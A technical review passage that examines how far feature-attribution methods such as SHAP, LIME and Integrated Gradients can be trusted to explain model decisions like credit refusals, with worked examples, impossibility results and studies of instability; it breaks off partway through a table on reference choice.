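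Contributions with opposite signs can also cancel. Suppose a high card balance adds 2.5 points to the risk, and many years of using the same card subtract 2.3. A layer that groups both under "credit cards" computes a net contribution of 0.2. If income contributes 0.8, it becomes the top reason, and the letter may not mention the balance, even though it hurt the application most. Adding the absolute values instead gives 4.8, which puts credit cards first but hides that almost half of the total was in the applicant's favour. The safest choice is probably to keep two totals for each group, one for the applicant and one against.

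A reader can inspect all of this arithmetic and object to it, but it would look the same if the attributions going into it were false.

### From attributions to rules

Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, built a more ambitious reporting layer. A time-series classifier takes a sequence of measurements, such as the voltages in a recorded heartbeat, and assigns it to a class. LIME and SHAP attach a number to every time step, which can mean hundreds of numbers that tell a doctor very little. PHAR converts them into a rule of the form "if the values at these time steps lie in these ranges, the class is A":

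1. It takes the absolute value of every attribution and keeps the time steps that exceed a cut-off, such as the 90th percentile.
2. It changes the values at those time steps at random, all together, and reruns the classifier on each altered copy.
3. It finds a range for each time step within which the class stays the same, and joins the ranges with "and".
4. It tries the rule on held-out recordings. *Coverage* is the share of recordings that satisfy the rule, and *confidence* is the share of those that the classifier puts in the expected class.

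PHAR therefore tests its rules against the classifier, which a reason-code table does not do. But it still uses the attributions to choose the time steps. Suppose SHAP wrongly gives a high attribution to a time step that the classifier ignores. Changing the data at that step never changes the class, so PHAR assigns the widest range it tried and keeps the condition. This condition may reduce the rule's coverage, but won't necessarily reduce the rule's confidence. And because PHAR uses absolute attribution values, a time step that counted against the class can become a condition for it.

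Mozolewski and colleagues tested the method on 43 datasets. On the 27 where they could compare both kinds of rule, median confidence was 0.92 for rules made from SHAP values and 0.82 for rules made from LIME. Median coverage was 0.10 for SHAP and 0.13 for LIME. Many of the rules were too long to understand quickly. The median across datasets was about 32 conditions per rule for SHAP and 20 for LIME.

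One of their examples is a heartbeat from the ECG200 dataset. The LIME rule had six conditions and the SHAP rule had nine, but they shared only time step 2. For comparison, the researchers used Anchors, which searches for rules directly instead of starting from attributions. Its rule had two conditions, on time steps 24 and 26, and neither time step appeared in the other rules. So a doctor could have received any of three readable but almost entirely different explanations of the same classification.

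The confidence scores do little to show which is best. The LIME and SHAP rules both scored 1.00, against 0.85 for Anchors, but each covered only 2 percent of the test recordings. The researchers reserved a quarter of the 200 recordings for testing, so 2 percent is probably just the one recording that the rule explains, and a rule that covers only its own case always has perfect confidence.

PHAR can also merge several rules into one. For this heartbeat, the merged rule had six conditions, drawn from all three methods, and again a confidence of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.02. It left out time step 2, the only one on which LIME and SHAP had agreed. A doctor who saw only the merged rule would not know that the methods had disagreed. Mozolewski and colleagues acknowledge that the rules depend on attributions that may be unstable. They did not measure the stability of the rules or show them to experts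 in the field.

### Same answers, different features

A high confidence score means that the rule and the classifier give the same answers. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) builds whole rule sets on this principle. It evolves rules to imitate a neural network, without using attributions, and scores each candidate's accuracy by how often its answer matches the network's. If a hospital replaces the network with the rules, the rules that make its decisions also explain them. If the hospital keeps the network and uses the rules to explain it, Rudin's objection applies, because the rules can match the network's answers while using different features.

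In *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024) measured how often that happens. They argue that a rule-based explainer should make the same decisions as the black box, use the same features, and rank them in the same order. They tested this on 30 datasets with random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines, using rules trained on the black boxes' decisions.

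The rules' decisions agreed closely with the black box's. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, averaged 0.82 to 0.83 on test data. The researchers also compared the features in each rule with the same number of top-ranked features from the black box, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. The average overlap was only 0.18 to 0.25. Short rules lose a lot for one mismatch, since a rule with one of the top two features and one other feature scores 0.33. Even so, the median overlap was zero for random forests and support vector machines.

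To remedy this, they gave the importance ranking to the algorithm that builds the rules, so that it searches for conditions on the top feature first and then adds the other features in order. The average overlap rose to between 0.68 and 0.76. The rules matched the black box's decisions slightly less often than before when each case had its own ranking, and clearly less often when all cases shared one.

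The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers scored the rules against the same ranking that had guided their construction. The rankings for individual cases came from SHAP, and the shared ranking came from permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model performs when one feature's values are shuffled. An overlap of 0.76 means that the rules follow the attribution, and they follow the black box only if the attribution does. If SHAP had put a feature the black box did not use at the top, a rule that copied the mistake would have scored better than one that avoided it. For the same reason, the low overlap for rules built without a ranking shows that the rules and the ranking disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

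A case from a credit dataset shows that a consistent rule may explain little. A boosted-tree model had wrongly rated a customer as a good risk. The rule built from the SHAP ranking had one condition, an instalment between 75.18 and 76.12, and a precision of 100 percent. The researchers also generated a rule for the opposite rating, which required a loan between 1,804 and 1,843 and an instalment of no more than 100.69. It covered the same customer and also had a precision of 100 percent. Both rules are easy to read and draw only on the two features that SHAP ranked highest, but it is hard to believe that the model rated this customer as good because the instalment fell in a range less than one unit wide.

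### Models inside decision rules

Many companies make final decisions using rules that take a model's output as an input. A phone company might offer a discount to any customer who is 45 or younger and whose risk of leaving, according to a model, is at least 0.5. The rules take in the model's score without its attributions, so a customer can see that the score was too low for a discount but not which facts made it low. *SMACE* (Lopardo, Garreau and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to trace such a decision back to the original features.

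SMACE scores each condition in the rule by how close the case is to the cut-off. All values are on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the distance to the cut-off. A condition that the case meets scores 1 − d, and one that it fails scores d − 1, so near misses get the largest negative scores. SMACE then runs SHAP on each model, takes the absolute values, and divides them by their sum to give every feature a share of the model's output. The final number for feature j is

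eⱼ = rⱼ + Σ rₘ · sⱼₘ

where rⱼ is the score of the condition on the feature itself (zero if there is none), rₘ is the score of the condition on model m, and sⱼₘ is the feature's share of that model's output.

Lopardo and colleagues worked through an example with three inputs, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and two simple models:

m₁ = x₂ + 2x₃

m₂ = 700x₁ − 500x₂ + 1000x₃

The system answers yes if x₁ ≤ 0.5, x₂ ≥ 0.6, m₁ ≥ 1 and m₂ ≤ 600. The case (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) gives m₁ = 0.9 and m₂ = 770, so it fails all four conditions. SMACE scored x₁ at −1.03, x₂ at −1.73 and x₃ at −0.54. No condition mentions x₃, so its whole score came through the two models, m₁ and m₂. Lopardo and colleagues call its negative sign correct because x₃ contributes a lot to m₂, which is over its limit.

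The models are simple enough to check this by hand. An average case has 0.5 for every input, which gives an m₂ of 600. In this case m₂ is 170 higher, because x₁ adds 70, x₂ adds 200, and x₃ subtracts 100. So x₃ brought m₂ closer to its limit, and SMACE counted this against x₃ because taking the absolute value had removed the sign. In m₁, x₃ did count against a yes. By a rough calculation, x₃ should get about −0.3 for its effect on m₁ and +0.25 for its effect on m₂, which nearly cancel. SMACE's formula shows that it drops signs, but a reader would need the original SHAP values to see that this mattered here.

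What the scores mean also matters. In a simpler test without models, the same case missed one cut-off by 0.1 and another by 0.5. SMACE scored the near miss at −0.9 and the wide miss at −0.5, while SHAP gave both −0.08. Lopardo and colleagues count the tie as a failure of SHAP. But either miss alone was enough for a no, so equal scores make sense as an account of what caused the decision. SMACE instead measures how close the case is to each cut-off, so reading its scores as shares of the blame would be a mistake.

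The researchers then tested the methods on three realistic systems, using 100 rejected cases for each. They altered the features that each method identified as responsible for the rejection and measured how often the decision changed. SMACE did better than SHAP and LIME on a system for choosing cancer treatment and equalled SHAP on fraud detection. On offers to phone customers, the error bars of all three methods overlapped. The test shows whether a method identifies a useful set of features, but it doesn't test how the method ranks them, which is SMACE's main claimed advantage.

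### Chains of models

A lender may also buy an input, such as a credit score, that another company's model produced. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) proposed passing attributions backwards through a stack of different models, for instance from a tree model to the neural network that supplies its features. In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (2022), Chen, Lundberg and Lee extended the idea to models that belong to separate institutions, which they say is common in finance. On biological, health and financial data, their method gave equally salient explanations about ten times faster than methods that work on any model.

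A simple example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a credit bureau computes a score s = 2D + L from high debt (D) and late payments (L), and the lender adds 6 points of risk for anyone with a score of 2 or more. An applicant with both problems scores 3 and gets the 6 points. The lender attributes all 6 to the bureau's score. The bureau attributes two thirds of the score to debt and one third to late payments, so passing the 6 points back in proportion gives 4 to debt and 2 to late payments.

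But the late payments made no difference, because an applicant with high debt scores at least 2 with or without them, and an applicant without high debt scores at most 1. A Shapley calculation on the two models together gives 6 to debt and 0 to late payments. Each company's attribution was correct for its own model, and completeness held at every step, so neither company could have found the error alone. The proportional split would have been exact if the lender's risk had risen in a straight line with the score. Checking whether the split is exact requires running the two models together, which the companies may not allow.

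### Letting rules decide the easy cases

A hybrid model uses rules to decide cases where it can, so fewer cases need attributions. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) describes one called a Hybrid Rule Set. It first checks the positive rules and answers yes if the case satisfies any of them. Otherwise, it checks the negative rules and answers no if the case satisfies any of those. If no rule applies, the black box decides. Wang and Lin call the share of cases decided by rules the model's *transparency*, and training balances it against the number of errors and the length of the rules.

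One test used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Two rules classified 71.6 percent of the test cases. One of them predicts a low income for people aged 41 or younger who have no capital gains, work less than 40 hours a week and are not married to a civilian. The whole system was right 85.0 percent of the time, compared with 85.6 percent for its black box alone. On data from a survey on juvenile delinquency, two rules classified 80 percent of cases, and the system's accuracy was 90.6 percent, compared with 90.4 percent for the black box. But on two other datasets, about shopping coupons and police searches, accuracy fell steadily as the rules classified more cases.

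When a rule applies, it is the reason for the decision, and the black box's prediction is irrelevant. That prediction may well differ from the rule's, since Wang and Lin fit the rules after training the black box and the rules can correct its mistakes. When they differ, a SHAP calculation on the black box would explain a decision that the system did not make.

However, whether a person gets a readable decision depends partly on what the model predicts. The census model has no positive rules, so every prediction of a high income comes from the black box. If a lender's hybrid had rules only for approvals, every refusal would come from the black box, and refused applicants, who most need a reason, would have no rule to explain the decision.

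The boundary between rules and black box can also be arbitrary. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, point out that hybrids can give identical answers to every case but send different cases to the rules. When they retrained Hybrid Rule Sets with the same settings but different random seeds, the share of cases that the rules decided varied widely. Their method, HybridCORELS, lets the user set a minimum share and guarantees it on the training data, but not for later applicants. It also doesn't determine which applicants the rules will cover.

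Wang and Lin say that their model is not an explainer, and that the cases it leaves to a black box still need an explainer. In the census example, those cases are 28 percent of the people. If the explainer is an attribution method, a transparent layer can show those people how it processed the attributions, but not that the attributions were right.

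## Does an attribution tell you how the model would behave?

An applicant who reads "high debt" in a refusal letter will probably conclude that less debt would have lowered the risk score. That is true in the two-feature lending model, though the attribution understated how much the score would fall. In other models, the score can move in the opposite direction from the one the applicant would expect.

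Suppose a model takes one feature and computes f(x) = x² − x. The case to explain has x = 1, so the output is 0. In the reference population, x has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, so the average output is 0.6. Completeness then leaves only one possible attribution, because a single feature must account for the whole gap:

φ = 0 − 0.6 = −0.6

Raising x would raise the output, even though the attribution is negative. The slope of f is 2x − 1, which is +1 at x = 1, and raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11. The attribution is calculated correctly, since the output is 0.6 below the population's average. But that average depends on the model's behaviour over the whole population, while the slope depends only on its behaviour right around the case.

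The example belongs to a family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They proved that if a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1, with references like this one, has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. With n = 2 and the reference above, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens in about 30 percent of draws.

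### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a much more general result, which covers every attribution method that has completeness and *linearity*. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, feature j gets the same attribution as it would if fⱼ were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties for reasonably smooth models, and so does the most common version of SHAP, but LIME has neither.

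The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature changes by up to δ and the others stay fixed. The user compares two hypotheses, for example that raising the feature raises the output (the null hypothesis) and that raising it lowers the output (the alternative). The user knows nothing about the model except the attribution, and uses it to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. *Specificity* is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each probability is for the worst case among all models that fit the hypothesis.

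A user who ignores the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis 30 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Any such guesser's two rates sum to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on the attribution can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The result needs two assumptions. First, the reference must include some values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. Second, the class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size with the common ReLU activation are flexible enough, because their outputs consist of straight-line pieces.

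The proof works because the attribution depends on the model's behaviour far from the case, while the user is asking about behaviour near it. For a model with one feature, a case at x = 1 and a single reference point at 0, completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). We can extend any short curve around x = 1, rising or falling, leftwards so that f(0) equals f(1), which makes the attribution zero. If the reference is a population, we can tilt a straight piece outside the neighbourhood until the average has the value we need, and linearity extends the argument to models with many features. So for any local behaviour and any number, some model has that behaviour and that number as its attribution.

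The bound holds because a rising model and a falling model can both get an attribution of 0. The user sees the same number for both, so must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability, h, in each case. Specificity is then at most 1 − h because of the rising model, and sensitivity is at most h because of the falling model.

The output of the lender's tree ensemble moves in steps, so the model doesn't strictly meet the flexibility assumption, but the same construction still works. If the lender retrained the model and changed its predictions only for applicants quite unlike this one, this applicant's attribution could change even though every small edit to their application would have exactly the same effect as before.

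People do draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to find out which eligibility criteria affected the measured benefit of a treatment. Liu and colleagues took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect. That may be true of the criteria they examined, but even a value of exactly zero does not establish that a criterion has no effect.

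### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem is about guarantees. It shows that some pair of models will defeat any rule for reading attributions, but the particular model a lender has trained may be better behaved. A user who knows something more about the model may also escape the bound. If the model is linear, for instance, the attribution of a feature is

φ = w(x − x′)

where w is the feature's weight. Someone who knows how far the applicant is from the reference can divide by that distance and recover the weight exactly. The sign of the attribution alone is still not enough. An applicant with less debt than the reference gets a negative attribution for debt in a model where more debt always means more risk, and a reason-code letter does not include the distance needed to work this out.

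The plain gradient, the slope of the output at the actual input, is also an exception. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for small enough changes it can separate models that are nearly flat in a feature from models that are clearly not, with a sensitivity and specificity of 1. Complete and linear methods can still do no better than guessing at this task. But the gradient may be useless for a larger change, such as an applicant paying off half of their debt.

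The most dependable method is to rerun the model on changed inputs. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, random queries near the case will eventually detect any sizeable effect and will never report one that doesn't exist. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of ten pixels that might contain a watermark. A user needs roughly 20,000 evaluations to detect, with over 90 percent probability, whether a 5 percent change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1 percent. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, but is small for one feature. The lender's attribution software already reruns the model many times per applicant. The lender could use a few of those runs to compute the risk at half the debt and include the result in the letter.

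### Tests on eight datasets

Trained networks might still be regular enough for attributions to work in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs). They trained ten neural networks on each, picked 20 test cases, and made 20 copies of each case with one feature moved by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. They used the networks' outputs on these copies as the true answers for two tasks.

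| Task | True answer | Guess from the attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recourse: which way should the feature move to increase the output? | Whether the average output is higher for the raised copies or the lowered ones | Raise it if the attribution is above a threshold |
| Spurious features: does the output depend on this feature near this case? | Whether the output varies more than it does for 80 percent of comparable changes | It does if the attribution's absolute value is above a threshold |

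They tried 40 thresholds for each method to make it more likely that one would work well. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, on both tasks. Integrated Gradients usually did worse with a reference of all zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum, but often neither reference gave results much better than chance.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, three methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. On tabular data, these methods sometimes did much better than chance but failed in many cases. On images, every method was comparable to guessing. They suggest that networks trained on tabular data can be quite simple, so the gradient at one point gives more information about how the model behaves nearby.

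SHAP was not designed to estimate local slopes, which is a fair defence of the method but does not help a lender whose applicants read the letter as advice. The researchers found much the same result when they moved features by anything from 1 to 50 percent of their range, so it does not depend on the changes being tiny.

### Two ways to remove a feature

The theorem covers only one of the two main versions of SHAP. They differ in how they compute v(S), the model's average output when it has only the features in the group S. Sarpong and Commey write them as

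Intervention: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X′_rest) ]

Conditioning: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here E stands for an average. The intervention version keeps the applicant's values for the features in S and fills in the rest from randomly chosen members of the reference population, whether or not the combination makes sense. The conditioning version, Lundberg and Lee's original definition, averages only over people who share the applicant's values for those features. The two versions agree if the features are independent.

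Suppose a model computes risk as 6D, where D is 1 for high debt and 0 otherwise. The application also records C, which is 1 for someone with many credit cards, and the model ignores it. Half of all applicants have high debt, and they are exactly the ones with many cards. For an applicant with both, the average outputs are:

| Known features | Intervention | Conditioning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 3 |
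| C only | 3 | 6 |
| D only | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

Under intervention, C never changes the average, so C gets 0 and D gets 3. Under conditioning, learning that the applicant has many cards reveals that they also have high debt, which raises the average from 3 to 6. C therefore gets 3 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of 1.5, and D gets the other 1.5. *RelShap* (2026) shows the same pattern for linear models in which one feature determines another. Half of the dependent feature's attribution moves to the feature that determines it, even if the model gives that determining feature a weight of zero.

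A letter that cited "too many credit cards" here would misstate what the model used, and cancelling the cards would not change the score. But intervention also has a drawback. To compute the value of 3 for "C only", the software must run the model on people with many cards and no high debt, who do not exist in this population. This model still gives a sensible answer because it ignores C, but a more complex one might give arbitrary answers for such people. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, use intervention by default, which can inflate the apparent importance of correlated features.

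Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between intervention and conditioning should depend on the application. They prefer intervention for credit risk, where the applicant needs to know what the model responds to, and conditioning for biological discovery, where the researcher cares about the relationships in the data. An auditor might also find conditioning useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that some researchers welcome credit for features with no direct effect, because it can reveal indirect influence. For example, if a model never receives applicants' religion but relies on their neighbourhood, which predicts it, conditioning can assign some credit to religion.

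Conditioning can also reverse cause and effect. Suppose losing a job tends to put people into debt. Job losses are then more common than usual among people with high debt, so conditioning on debt gives it credit for part of the job loss's effect on the score. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Its method, DAG-SHAP, divides the credit among the arrows instead of the features, and can switch on the effect of a job loss on debt separately from its direct effect on the score. Job loss then gets credit for both routes, and debt gets credit only for the part of the debt that the job loss did not cause. However, someone has to supply the diagram, and a mistake in it would carry over into the attributions.

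### Counterexamples to Shapley scores

Shapley values can be misleading with either intervention or conditioning. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found examples in models whose features are independent, where both versions give the same result. They compared Shapley values with sufficient sets of features, whose values guarantee the output whatever the other features are. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set with no unnecessary members, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

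The simplest counterexample comes from a later paper by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. A model has two features and these outputs:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is (1,1), with an output of 1. As long as x₁ is 1, changing x₂ does nothing, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with only x₁ known, 1.25 with only x₂ known, and 1 with both known. The Shapley values are therefore

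φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

φ₂ = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

x₁ gets no credit even though it can change the output, and all the credit goes to the feature that cannot. This happens because learning x₁ first raises the average output by 0.25, learning it second lowers the average by 0.25, and the two effects cancel. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a continuous model with real-valued features where the same problem occurs, so sudden jumps in the output are not the cause.

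To see how common such cases are, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions that turn four yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no answer, on all sixteen inputs each. In 99.7 percent of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero score for at least one input. In 62 percent, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input, and in 12 percent a relevant feature scored zero. A function counts even if only one of its sixteen inputs is affected, so the rates for single decisions are lower. They recorded 105,184 misrankings across about 1.05 million combinations of function and input, so at most about one combination in ten was affected. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) later proved that misranking occurs for functions with any number of yes-or-no features.

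Most of those functions look nothing like a trained model, so Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six datasets. An irrelevant feature scored higher than a relevant one for 3 to 59 percent of inputs, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, at least two of the three top-ranked features were irrelevant for 26 percent of inputs, which would be a serious problem for a letter that lists three reasons. The datasets were mainly artificial logic problems, so it isn't clear how often a credit model would behave this way. The SHAP software also introduced errors, and its ranking of the features matched the ranking by exact Shapley values for only 3.5 percent of inputs.

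A defender of Shapley values can reply that they were meant to measure how much each feature moves the average output, not its relevance. They do that correctly in every one of these examples. Relevance also has weaknesses. It takes into account every combination of features, including ones that never occur, and by itself it does not distinguish a feature that could change the output a lot from one that could barely change it. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that a score of zero for a crucial feature would mislead people under any interpretation, and points out that earlier researchers had recommended Shapley values on the grounds that only features without influence get zero. The critics are right about how readers will understand the scores. In the two-feature example, an applicant who was told about x₂ could keep working on it without ever changing the output.

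### Corrected scores

Huang and Marques-Silva initially doubted that a better definition would help. For some kinds of model, Shapley values can be computed quickly but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so a score that was zero for exactly the irrelevant features would probably be slow to compute. The following year, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traced the faults to the choice of v(S) and proposed replacements, which are at least as hard to compute as the original.

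Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but set v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and to 0 otherwise. In the example above, the sufficient sets are exactly those that contain x₁, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. They show that under this definition a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

The new scores depend on which changes in the output count. A lender using the earlier model, Risk = 2D + L + 3DL, might refuse anyone with 2 or more points. If only a change of decision counts, high debt (D) is sufficient by itself and late payments (L) are not, so D gets 1 and L gets 0. If any change in the score counts, neither feature is sufficient without the other, and each gets ½. The original Shapley values were 3.5 for D and 2.5 for L. The scores of 1 and 0 are the most useful to an applicant who wants to know why they were refused, but they don't show that late payments raised the risk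 from 2 to 6, which a lender setting an interest rate would want to know.

The team's software, nuSHAP, estimates the corrected scores by sampling. For complex models, it checks whether a set of features is sufficient only against a limited collection of inputs, such as the training data, so a set that passes could still fail for a new applicant. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and gives more weight to the top places. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which fits the MNIST digits, where the average was 0.00, and five other datasets, where it was between 0.05 and 0.21. But on two small datasets the averages were 0.70 and 0.84, so the correction sometimes makes little difference.

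Scoring every insufficient set as 0 also discards information, since some of these sets come closer to guaranteeing the output than others. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva therefore measure how effectively each feature, when it keeps its actual value, excludes *adversarial examples*, which are altered inputs that change the prediction (*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, 2025). They define one score with Shapley's formula and another with the Banzhaf index, a related measure of voting power. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests that other scores, from research on database queries, could address the same drawbacks. None of these scores gives the size or direction of a change in the output, so an applicant would still need someone to rerun the model to find these out.

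### Steering a language model

Researchers can also test attributions by changing a feature inside a model and observing the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. Its internal numbers are hard to interpret directly, so they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites those numbers as a combination of 32,768 directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers call these directions features, and they often have a recognisable meaning.

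The researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple weighted sum, to tell from these features whether a movie review was positive or negative, and it was right 76 percent of the time. They computed SHAP values for the probe's output and averaged them over 2,000 sentences. They then steered the language model by changing 116 features, one at a time. For each, they increased the feature's activation at the last word fragment of a sentence, in proportion to its usual strength, converted the result back into the model's internal values, and let the model continue. They measured how far this shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The baseline was the same conversion with no feature changed, so that the autoencoder's errors would not count as an effect.

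They asked whether features with larger attributions had larger effects (importance), and whether the sign of the attribution matched the direction of the effect (direction). They repeated the test with a small neural network as the probe. These are the rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
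| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |

An asterisk marks a correlation that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. SHAP weakly predicted which features mattered and did not predict the direction of their effects. The linear probe's own weights, which anyone can read without an attribution method, showed the reverse pattern. When the researchers steered every position in the sentence instead of only the last, the results for the linear probe were similar, but no correlation for the neural network remained significant. In ten smaller trials with 20 random features each, the averages for the linear probe were also similar, though no single correlation remained significant after correction.

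For the linear probe, the failure on direction is easy to explain. A feature's averaged SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation in the 2,000 sentences and its average in the 100 background sentences used as the reference. Both groups are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference is probably mostly chance. If a feature happens to be slightly less active in the larger group, its SHAP value has the opposite sign to its weight. Steering always raises the activation, so its effect on the probe has the same sign as the weight. The result is therefore good evidence against averaging signed SHAP values in this way, but weaker evidence against SHAP values for individual cases.

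Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested individual cases by switching features off in 100 sentences. Among the features active in each sentence, that sentence's SHAP values had a direction correlation of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged values. The match was better but still poor. The probes may account for part of the remaining gap, because the SHAP values described a probe's output while the researchers measured the language model's, and the two may not use a feature in the same way.

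Comparing attribution methods with one another would not have exposed these problems. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 on the neural-network probe, far more strongly than any of them correlated with the measured effects.

In a final test, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew what caused a change in sentiment. When they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP was fairly good at identifying the features whose activation had changed, scoring 0.79 where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, SHAP scored 0.52, although the language model's preference moved in the expected direction for 77 percent of these sentences. The researchers suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to stand out.

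## How much do attributions change when they should not?

Suppose a lender's software prints two letters explaining the same refusal, and they give different reasons. If only the software's random sample changed, the difference is an error. Both letters may be right, however, if the lender switched to another reference or attribution method or retrained the model, or if the applicant corrected a small detail on the form. The letters would then describe different comparisons, quantities, models or applicants. Someone who sees only the letters cannot tell which of these changes occurred.

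### A new random sample

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a dataset of German credit applicants. A neural network refused one applicant with high confidence. In one run of SHAP, the features that counted most were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run, for the same model, applicant and prediction, they were savings, the checking account and credit history. A given model, applicant and reference population have only one correct set of Shapley values, so at least one of the lists was wrong.

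Each run compared the applicant with 100 people drawn at random from the training data. Chen and colleagues proved that SHAP values computed against a whole population equal the average of the values computed against each member alone. A sample of 100 people only estimates that average. The software also samples groups of features. Hwang and colleagues could not hold that sampling constant, so they do not attribute all the variation to the choice of people.

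In one study, five SHAP runs per case on four datasets disagreed substantially, even where the model was confident. A common measure, the distance between two lists of contributions, can understate this disagreement. If two features contribute 1.00 and 0.99 in one run and 0.99 and 1.00 in the next, the distance is small, but a letter explaining the decision would give a different top reason.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a measure that concentrates on the ranking. They run the explainer many times on one case, so that each feature has a spread of contributions. For two features with spreads p and q, the separability is

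d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

Separability is 0 if the spreads coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is *k-stable* if k is the largest number of top features for which every pair's separability exceeds a threshold, which Conti and colleagues set at 0.9. If both spreads are normal with the same standard deviation, a separability of 0.9 requires averages about 2.7 standard deviations apart. In the lending example, debt contributed 3.5 and late payments 2.5, so the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.37 to meet that threshold. At 0.37, about 3 percent of single runs would still rank late payments first if the errors are independent.

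Conti and colleagues explained 50 cases from each of four datasets, running each explainer 50 times per case. With a random forest as the black box, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME in every case on two datasets, and in 74 and 96 percent of cases on the others. On the first two, SHAP's values were practically identical across runs. The apparent conflict with Hwang and colleagues' results probably arises largely because they drew new people for every run, whereas Conti and colleagues appear to have kept the same background data.

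A longer list of reasons can be more repeatable than a shorter one. On a dataset about customers leaving a company, LIME's top four features were clearly separate from the rest in about 30 percent of cases, and its top six in about 60 percent. A letter listing six reasons would therefore be more likely to give the same ones each time than a letter listing four, though perhaps in a different order.

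### A different reference

In the lending model, Risk = 2D + L + 3DL, the applicant has both high debt (D) and late payments (L), and the original reference had neither. Suppose the lender now compares the applicant with (0,1), a person who also pays late but does not have high debt. That person's risk is 1, so the gap to explain is 5 instead of 6. High debt accounts for the whole gap, and late payments contribute nothing because both people have them.

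| Reference | Risk of the reference | Contribution of debt | Contribution of late payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0), neither problem | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
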